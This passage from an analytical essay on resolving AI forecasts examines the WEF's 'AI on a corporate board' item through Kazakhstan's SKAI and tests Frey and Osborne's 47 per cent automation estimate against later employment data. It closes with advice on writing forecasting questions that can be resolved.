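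Denmark has compiled its census from government registers, without sending forms to households, since 1981. If a population register is a "big-data source", the event described in the census item happened 34 years before the survey. Respondents who knew this could tick "it has already happened", and their answers presumably count towards the 82.9 per cent, along with those of people who were making a prediction. If "big data" means newer sources such as phone records, the event has probably not happened, because countries that drop the traditional census have generally turned to registers. A question writer who had looked for precedents would have found Denmark and either excluded registers or dropped the item.

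### A share of respondents is not a probability

The Brier scores in the table treat the share of respondents who expected an event by a given date as its probability, which is a shaky assumption. The Forum asked for a date rather than a probability, and someone giving a single date will probably choose the point by which the event is as likely as not. If all 816 respondents had thought an AI director 45 per cent likely by 2025, they would all have chosen a later date and the published share would have been zero, whereas at 55 per cent it would have been 100 per cent.

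A share of 45.2 per cent therefore shows only that this proportion of respondents put the chance at 50 per cent or more. Their average probability could be as low as

0.452 × 0.5 + 0.548 × 0 = 0.226

if the believers were barely convinced and everyone else was certain it would not happen. It could be as high as

0.452 × 1 + 0.548 × 0.5 = 0.726

if the believers were certain and the rest were nearly persuaded. The Brier score for a "yes" would then be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.60, and for a "no" anywhere from 0.05 to 0.53. The figures of 0.30 and 0.20 are one point within each range.

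The World Economic Forum also published an average expected year for each item, which was 2026 for the AI director. This average excludes everyone who answered "never". If 60 of 100 people say "never" and the other 40 say 2026, the average is 2026, even though most of the group doesn't expect the event to happen.

### SKAI joins a board

In October 2025, Samruk-Kazyna, the sovereign wealth fund that holds Kazakhstan's large state companies, presented an AI system called SKAI to the country's president as a "digital independent member of the Board of Directors" with voting rights, according to its *First in the Region* (2025). SKAI runs on a Kazakh language model and draws on the board's decisions since 2008. Marabai reported in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* that it would vote on strategic and financial matters. Someone who relied on the news that week to resolve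 a prediction that an AI would join a board would have answered yes.

The fund's own records also support a "yes". Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, from the 2025 annual report, lists SKAI as an elected member from 26 September 2025 and records that it took part in six of seven meetings. The fund's online list, *Board of Directors*, still included SKAI as a member in August 2026.

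Even the stock exchange, KASE, seems to have counted SKAI as a board member. KASE's *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2025) reported that the board had six people after a director left on 25 September. Three months later the government elected one more person, and KASE's *Changes in composition of the Board of Directors* (2025) gave the new total as "eight people". The total reaches eight only if SKAI is included. One director left and another joined in spring 2026, and KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026) again reported eight people.

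Other details make SKAI look more like an adviser. According to the annual report, the board uses AI to process information, analyse data and prepare recommendations. That is around level 4 of the ten levels of automation. The report includes biographies of the seven human directors but not of SKAI. The *Board of Directors* chapter of the 2025 sustainability report counts four independent directors, all human, although the fund had introduced SKAI as independent.

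At its first meeting, on 17 October 2025, SKAI reported that Samruk-Kazyna's support for domestic producers had risen by 75 per cent in a year. The fund's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) says the system can make decisions on each agenda item, but doesn't mention any vote it cast. The attendance table in the annual report doesn't show how anyone voted.

The name SKAI is also ambiguous, which is a further problem for question writers. Samruk-Kazyna's *Годовой Отчет за 2025 год*, the Russian edition of the annual report, also uses the name for a planned family of AI assistants for seven areas, including procurement, finance and personnel. The question "Will SKAI approve purchases by 2028?" could refer to the board member or to one of these assistants.

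### Can software be a director?

Kazakh company law probably doesn't allow SKAI to be a director. According to an OECD questionnaire, only natural persons could be directors under the country's 1998 company law, which has since been replaced. The rule seems to have survived. *Summary of the Constitution of the Company*, drafted for the state railway's planned share listing in Hong Kong, says that "only individuals" may serve on the railway's board. But it covers only the railway's charter, and a separate law governs Samruk-Kazyna, the fund that owns the railway. SKAI's legal status is therefore unclear, but an official list of members is not enough to establish that it is legally a director.

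Even if SKAI's vote is lawful, it might change little. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana News that SKAI has only one vote and that people will write its instructions, which outsiders will never see. If a board of eight decides by simple majority, any five of its seven human members can decide a matter without SKAI's vote. IT specialists who spoke to the same outlet called the appointment a publicity stunt, though one thought a system trained on well-organised data could be useful.

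SKAI also had predecessors. Fergana News reports that Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, appointed an algorithm called VITAL to its board in May 2014 and gave it a vote on investments. This matters a great deal for the grade because the firm announced the appointment ten months before the survey. The Finnish company Tieto put a system called Alicia T. on the leadership team of a data unit in 2016, and International Holding Company in Abu Dhabi gave its board an AI observer without a vote in 2024. Neither of these two systems is a director on a strict reading.

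The grade depends on the standard of proof:

- If a company's announcement is enough, VITAL had already settled the item in 2014 and the resolver should annul it.
- If the system has to appear on an official list of directors, SKAI qualifies, and the answer is yes unless VITAL was on such a list too.
- If the system has to be a director in law, the answer is no on the present evidence.

The deadline is also ambiguous. Ten years from the survey ended in March 2025, six months before SKAI joined the board, but the heading "by 2025" could mean the end of that year, three months after it joined. The respondents' score is therefore 0.30 if an official list is enough and the whole of 2025 counts, and 0.20 if the appointment has to be lawful or the ten-year limit is strict.

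An official list is probably the best standard for the item as written, because it requires only a place "on" a board. But the Forum filed the item under "AI and decision-making", and no record shows that SKAI has changed a decision. A "yes" would therefore be a *spurious resolution*, one that meets the wording but not the intention.

SKAI may not keep its board seat for long. The fund got a new head on 1 December 2026, as Kemelova (2026) reported in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*, and the president called for major reform. Smolina (2026), in *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund*, links the overhaul to a corruption scandal. A question about whether an AI "is" a director should therefore give the date on which the resolver will check the list of directors.

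### What "first" does to a forecast

The AI director was the least expected of the 21 tipping points, but it has arguably happened. While 78.2 per cent of respondents expected driverless cars to make up a tenth of all cars on US roads by 2025, the actual share was nowhere near that. One willing company was enough for an AI director, whereas the driverless car prediction depended on millions of drivers changing their cars.

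A "first" can be likely even when nearly every institution rejects the idea. Suppose there are 50,000 companies large enough to attract notice, and each has a 1 in 25,000 chance of announcing an AI director within ten years. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 1/25,000)^50,000 ≈ 0.86

Only two of the 50,000 companies would be expected to do it, and the human role on the other 49,998 boards would be unchanged. Questions about the first case help show whether something is possible, but they provide almost no information about how common it is. They also reward forecasters for guessing how much some institution wants the publicity.

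The same problem would arise if the running claim became "Which government will be the first to let AI run its routine decisions?", because a small state could decide the answer with an announcement. Asking how many of 20 named governments meet the default definition in 2030 would take longer to resolve, but no single government could decide the result.

### Rewriting the old claims

Each of the old claims could have been a usable question with the knowledge available when it was made. These versions are shortened, and the full criteria would also need sources and edge cases:

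| Original claim | Main fault | Possible question |
|---|---|---|
| There will be fewer middle managers in the 1980s | Nobody defined the group | Will 50 named companies have fewer employees in 1985 than in 1958 who report to one manager and supervise another? |
| Machines will be able to manage corporations by 1985 | An unused ability leaves no evidence | Will a program run all purchasing at one factory during 1984 without anyone changing an order? |
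| AI will perform 30 per cent of corporate audits by 2025 | "Perform" covers both helping and replacing | Will the four largest accounting firms report that software did at least 30 per cent of their audit tests in 2025? |
| A government will replace its census with big data by 2025 | It may have happened already | How many of the countries that sent census forms to households in 2011 will have abolished them by 31 December 2025? |
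| An AI will sit on a corporate board by 2025 | One announcement can settle it | Will the law in any of ten named countries let a company appoint software as a director on 31 December 2025? |

Some of these questions lose part of the original predictions' meaning. Leavitt and Whisler's forecast was about computers, but a fall in the number of people between two layers of management doesn't show that computers caused it. The law on directors is easy to look up and hard to fake, but it wouldn't show whether software influences any board.

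A better test of influence would be whether an AI's vote ever changed a board's decision. Boards rarely publish who voted for what, so a forecaster could ask a few companies with AI members to publish their votes before the question opens. If they refuse, a panel could interview the human directors about decisions on which they and the software disagreed.

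## Checking the forecast that 47 per cent of US jobs could be automated

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) gave the best-known figure in the debate about machines and work, estimating that about 47 per cent of US jobs were at risk from computers. Researchers have compared this figure with later employment and found no losses on that scale. Frey and Osborne reply that they never predicted such losses. Both sides have a point, because the paper estimates what computers could do but gives only a vague indication of when employers would use them.

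### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 per cent

Frey and Osborne, who both work at Oxford University, made the estimate in five steps:

1. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand. An occupation got a 1 if they thought that the latest equipment could do all its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. They chose occupations they felt confident about.
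2. They took nine ratings of each occupation from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database. The ratings cover things that computers found hard: handling objects (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces), creativity (originality and fine arts) and social skill (perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others).
3. They trained a statistical model on the 70 labels. The model, a Gaussian process classifier, learns which combinations of ratings go with a 1 and gives each occupation a probability between 0 and 1.
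4. They applied the model to 702 occupations, which had about 138 million jobs in 2010.
5. They called an occupation high-risk if its probability was at least 0.7, and added up the jobs in all the high-risk occupations.

Frey and Osborne checked the model by training it on half of the labels and testing it on the other half, 100 times with different halves. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, it ranked the two correctly about 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But this shows only that the model can reproduce the group's opinions. Frey and Osborne acknowledge that whether a job is truly automatable "can be judged only once an occupation is computerised".

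Some of those opinions look doubtful. The economists Coelli and Borland (2019) note in *Behind the headline number* that the group gave 37 of the 70 occupations a 1, including accountants and auditors, whose work involves interviewing staff and giving advice. The group also had to assume that the necessary data existed, although collecting information is a large part of many skilled jobs. The model also tends to give higher probabilities to occupations that need more manual dexterity, which Frey and Osborne had described as an obstacle to automation.

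### The effect of the cut-off

Nothing in the data makes 0.7 the right cut-off. Coelli and Borland recalculated the share of US jobs at high risk with other cut-offs, and with two simpler models (variants of logistic regression) trained on the same 70 labels:

| Cut-off | Frey and Osborne's model | Simple model | Simple model with curves and interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 64.2% | 57.5% | 56.8% |
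| 0.70 | 48.2% | 53.9% | 55.0% |
| 0.90 | 31.2% | 37.6% | 51.2% |
| 0.95 | 16.7% | 30.5% | 46.5% |

(The figure for Frey and Osborne's model at 0.7 is one percentage point above the published one, presumably because the employment data differ slightly.) A newspaper could have reported that computers threatened almost two thirds of jobs, or less than a third, with the same judgements about every occupation.

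A cut-off also discards information. Suppose four occupations of equal size have probabilities of 0.95, 0.72, 0.68 and 0.05. With a cut-off of 0.7, half of the jobs count as high risk, and with 0.65, three quarters do. Averaging the probabilities gives an expected share of 60 per cent and needs no cut-off.

Other researchers started from the same labels and got much lower figures. Arntz and colleagues used a survey of individual workers, who may do different tasks under the same job title, and put 9 per cent of US jobs at risk. Hyee, writing for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, cites estimates of 10 per cent for the United States and 14 per cent on average across countries. All these figures describe what machines could do, so employment statistics can't directly show which is right.

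### Possible, but by when?

Frey and Osborne write, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." They explain that employers may not automate where labour is cheap, that regulation and political resistance can slow automation, and that technological progress is hard to predict.

But other passages sound like a forecast. The paper describes the high-risk occupations as potentially automatable over "perhaps a decade or two". It also treats the probabilities as a rough timeline, with computers likely to replace the highest-scoring occupations "relatively soon". In a later interview with the New Statesman, Frey called the estimate "the most methodologically solid prediction out there".

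Many readers took it as a forecast of job losses. *Oops* (2022), from the US technology think tank ITIF, describes it as an estimate that technology would probably eliminate 47 per cent of jobs over 20 years, and points out that this hadn't happened after nine. A 2022 article by the labour researcher Michael Handel for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) also treats it as a forecast that the number of jobs would fall by 47 per cent over 20 years, which means losing about a quarter of them each decade. Between 1999 and 2018, only 15 per cent of occupations, with 9 per cent of all jobs, shrank that fast.

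Nobody can score a claim about possibility this way, for the same reason that Simon's prediction about machines managing corporations was hard to grade. If supermarkets keep their cashiers, the machines may be inadequate, or they may work well but cost too much or annoy customers, so a resolver could eventually answer "yes" but could never answer "no".

Scoring the claim anyway can give a misleading result, as it does for telemarketers. Frey and Osborne gave them a probability of 0.99, and employment in the occupation fell by 51 per cent between 2019 and 2024, so this is one of the occupations where the estimate looks most insightful. But if the question is whether machines had fully replaced telemarketers by 2024, the answer is no, and the estimate gets a Brier score of 0.98, almost the worst possible.

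### Checks against employment data

A fairer test is whether employment grew more slowly in occupations with higher scores. Coelli and Borland compared the scores with the change in employment in 701 US occupations from 2013 to 2018, giving larger occupations more weight. Employment in high-risk occupations grew by about 7.4 per cent, compared with 10.9 per cent in the rest. This gap could easily be due to chance. The relationship was clearer when they used the full range of scores instead of the cut-off. Employment in an occupation scored 1 grew by 6.6 percentage points less, on average, than in one scored 0.

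Coelli and Borland then tested whether the scores added anything to the categories economists had used for years, which divide jobs into routine and non-routine, and into manual and cognitive. These categories alone explained 8.2 per cent of the variation in growth between occupations, and adding Frey and Osborne's scores raised this only to 8.4 per cent. Five years is a short test of a claim about a decade or two, but the older categories were tested over the same period.

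The forecast was far off for some occupations. Personal care aides, for example, were in the high-risk group, but their number rose from 1.14 million to over 2 million in five years.

Handel's 2022 article used a different comparison. It listed 27 occupations that well-known works on automation had given as examples of jobs at risk, and compared their growth with the BLS's own ten-year projections:

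| Occupations | Projected growth, 2008–18 | Actual growth, 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|
| All US occupations | 10.1% | 6.6% |
| The 27 examples | 7.8% | 7.5% |
| 10 examples exposed mainly to AI and robots | 8.7% | 13.9% |
| 17 examples also exposed to older computing | 7.1% | 2.7% |
| Computer programmers | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Telemarketers | −11.1% | −50.9% |

The 27 occupations grew slightly faster than employment as a whole, which is hard to reconcile with mass job losses. But the projection for them came so close partly because it was too low for the occupations exposed mainly to AI and too high for those exposed to older computing, and these errors cancelled out. It missed the collapse of programming and telemarketing jobs. Anyone who compares forecasts should therefore score each occupation or agency as well as the total. The list also isn't a sample of Frey and Osborne's high-risk group,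 since it includes occupations they considered low-risk, such as lawyers.

*Reassessing the impact of artificial intelligence on employment* (Handel, 2026) extended the comparison with data from 2010 to 2023. The evidence strongly supported the BLS's projections of gradual change and showed little sign of mass displacement or a break with earlier trends.

The most recent check of Frey and Osborne's scores is *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. It followed 70 occupations from 2019 to 2024, but these are not the 70 that Frey and Osborne labelled. Employment fell by an average of 3 per cent in the 36 high-risk occupations and 6 per cent in the 18 moderate-risk ones, and rose by 8 per cent in the 16 low-risk ones.

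A small occupation can shift these averages a lot, because every occupation counts equally, whatever its size. The number of fashion models, an occupation with a risk score of 0.98, rose by 131 per cent. Without fashion models, the high-risk average would be about −6 per cent, the same as the moderate-risk average. The medians, which are less sensitive to extreme cases, were −3.5 per cent for the high-risk group, −7.5 per cent for the moderate-risk group and +0.5 per cent for the low-risk group. Low-risk jobs still did best, but by a much smaller margin. The sample is also unusual, since it includes only occupations where Microsoft's AI assistant was either most or least applicable. The pandemic also disrupted employment during the period.

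The Chicago figures also allow an early check of the BLS's projections for 2019 to 2029. The BLS projected that the number of telemarketers would fall by 14 per cent over the decade, but by 2024 it had already fallen by 51 per cent. The number of interpreters and translators was projected to rise by 20 per cent, but had fallen by 9 per cent by 2024. The two sources count jobs somewhat differently, but gaps this large suggest that official projections are a better guide to total employment than to any one occupation.

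Outside the United States, the OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* uses labour force surveys to track 38 broad groups of occupations in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew by 6 per cent in high-risk jobs and 18 per cent in low-risk ones. Employment rose in every country, and Hyee notes that it didn't grow more slowly in countries with more jobs at risk. These checks suggest that risk scores help somewhat to predict which jobs will grow more slowly, but are very poor at predicting how many will disappear.

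### Frey and Osborne's replies

Osborne and Frey wrote in *Automation and the future of work* (2018) that their study "wasn't even a prediction". They compared their estimate to a hypothetical one from 1900, when over 40 per cent of American workers were in agriculture. That share is now under 2 per cent, so a high estimate of the jobs exposed to machines would have been reasonable. The comparison supports their claim about what could be automated, but if computers take a century to replace 47 per cent of jobs, the estimate will have been right without helping anyone plan for 2030.

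Frey and Osborne also criticised the lower estimates. They objected that Arntz and colleagues had included workers' sex, education and income, so a female taxi driver with a doctorate would appear safer from self-driving cars than a man who had driven a taxi for decades. They also noted that the model behind the 14 per cent estimate was less accurate than their own at reproducing the original labels. But a model that reproduces the labels better isn't necessarily better at identifying automatable jobs, since the labels may be wrong. Coelli and Borland partly agree with Frey and Osborne, attributing the gap between 9 and 47 per cent mainly to the survey's broad occupational groups rather than to real differences between workers in the same occupation.

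Osborne and Frey point to waiters as evidence for their model. The experts had labelled the job non-automatable, while the model classed it as automatable, and in 2016 the restaurant chain Eatsa opened without waiters. But one chain, like one AI on a company board, isn't evidence that a change will become common.

Frey and Osborne revisited the subject in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* in 2023, after chatbots had become popular. They accepted that AI could do much more than they had observed a decade earlier, including many social tasks that don't require meeting in person. They expected telemarketers, travel agents and call centre operators to disappear, but thought the main obstacles from 2013 would persist unless there were major breakthroughs. They declined to give a new headline figure, as Meyer (2023) reported in *‘Generative AI is not yet an automation technology’*.

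Broady and colleagues describe how robots and AI models have since reduced all three of the original obstacles. For example, robots can now recover after dropping an object. In a 2025 study, several language models averaged 82 per cent on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56 per cent for people.

### What the checks are too early to show

Most of the employment evidence predates today's AI. Coelli and Borland's data end in 2018, the OECD's in 2019, Handel's in 2023 and the Chicago paper's in 2024. These data are good evidence against a rapid collapse in employment after 2013, but weak evidence about how AI agents will affect office work by 2030.

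Newer studies had still not found mass replacement of workers. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now* measured changes in the labour market since ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Axios' *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* (2026) reports research from April which concluded that AI will change how people work but not replace them en masse.

The economist Levanon urges caution about all such findings because the detailed US figures on occupations within each industry pool three years of surveys. The 2023–25 edition therefore contains little information from 2025 and none from 2026, when companies began adopting AI faster. Levanon expects employment of claims adjusters, compensation and benefits specialists, and cost estimators to start falling within two to three years. These predictions are useful because employment in all three occupations was still growing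 or roughly flat. To make them resolvable, someone would have to specify the data series and the size of the fall, and allow for the delay in the figures.

Company announcements of job cuts are more current, but it is hard to tell what caused the cuts. Broady and colleagues report that Meta planned to lay off 10 per cent of its staff in May 2026 while reorganising its work around AI. US employers announced 300,749 job cuts from January to April 2026, about half as many as in the same months of 2025, so the total is not by itself evidence of widespread replacement by AI.

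### Capability, adoption and effect

Claims about AI in government can cause the same confusion. A study might find that AI could handle 80 per cent of an agency's decisions, and a headline might turn this into a prediction that it will. A question set should therefore separate *capability* (what a system can do), *adoption* (what an institution lets it do) and *effect* (what changes as a result). For housing benefit in one country, the three questions could be:

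| Type | Question | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | By the end of 2028, will a system agree with an expert panel on 1,000 old applications at least as often as caseworkers do? | A test run by the national auditor |
| Adoption | Will more than half of first decisions in 2030 take effect without an official acting on the case? | The agency's case records |
| Effect | Will the agency employ at least 25 per cent fewer caseworkers at the end of 2030 than at the end of 2025? | Payroll figures |

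Testing the system on old applications avoids the problem with the 2013 estimate, because the system can fail the test. The agency doesn't need to adopt the system first.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 90 per cent chance that the system will pass the test, a 30 per cent chance that the agency will adopt it if it passes, and a 40 per cent chance of the staff cuts if the agency adopts it. If the cuts can't happen any other way, their probability is

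0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.108

If no staff cuts happened, someone who had taken the 90 per cent as the chance of cuts would get a Brier score of 0.81, while a forecast of 10.8 per cent would score 0.01.

Even full adoption might not reduce staff. Handel pointed out in a 2022 article that automation can lower prices and so increase demand, and that employers often give workers new tasks. A benefits office that decides claims within minutes might attract more applications, and its caseworkers might move to appeals. The running claim is about adoption, so neither a high test score nor a fall in the number of caseworkers would settle it.

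### Naming a rival forecast

Handel had to work out after the fact what Frey and Osborne's estimate implied for employment, and Frey and Osborne reject that interpretation. The comparison would have been much more convincing if both sides had agreed in 2013 on a quantity to forecast, such as total employment in the high-risk occupations in 2023. Likewise, anyone who makes a bold claim about AI in institutions should name a rival forecast in advance, and both forecasts should give a number for the same quantity.

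The obvious forecast to compare with the running claim is that the existing trend will continue. Suppose software makes 40 per cent of an agency's first decisions in 2025, and the share has been rising by two percentage points a year. Extending the trend gives a forecast of 50 per cent in 2030, while a believer in the claim expects 80 per cent. If the actual share is 58 per cent, software does make most of the decisions, but the trend forecast is off by 8 points and the believer's by 22.

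The rival forecast should reflect what people already know, as the routine-work categories did in Coelli and Borland's test. It should also account for AI when a forecast that does so is available. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now considers AI's possible effects when it projects employment, and publishes *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* alongside its projections. The official forecast is therefore harder to beat than a simple trend, and a forecaster who claims special insight into AI should try to beat both.

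### Fixing the cut-off and the date

If a consultant scores 200 types of government decision for how easily AI could make them, the report should give how many score above each of several cut-offs, such as 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the expected number on the whole list that AI could make. Anyone who turns one of these figures into a forecasting question should choose the cut-off before seeing the results, to avoid picking the one that gives the most striking figure.

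The forecast also needs a fixed date, because "perhaps a decade or two" from 2013 could mean 2023 or 2033. ITIF takes the deadline to be 2033, while Handel takes it to be 2030. A resolvable version of the job-loss claim would be: "Will total US employment in the occupations that Frey and Osborne scored at 0.7 or above be at least 25 per cent lower in May 2033 than in May 2013?"

That question would also need a rule for handling changes to the list of occupations. Broady and colleagues started with data from 2019 partly because the government had switched to a new classification, which made earlier years harder to match.
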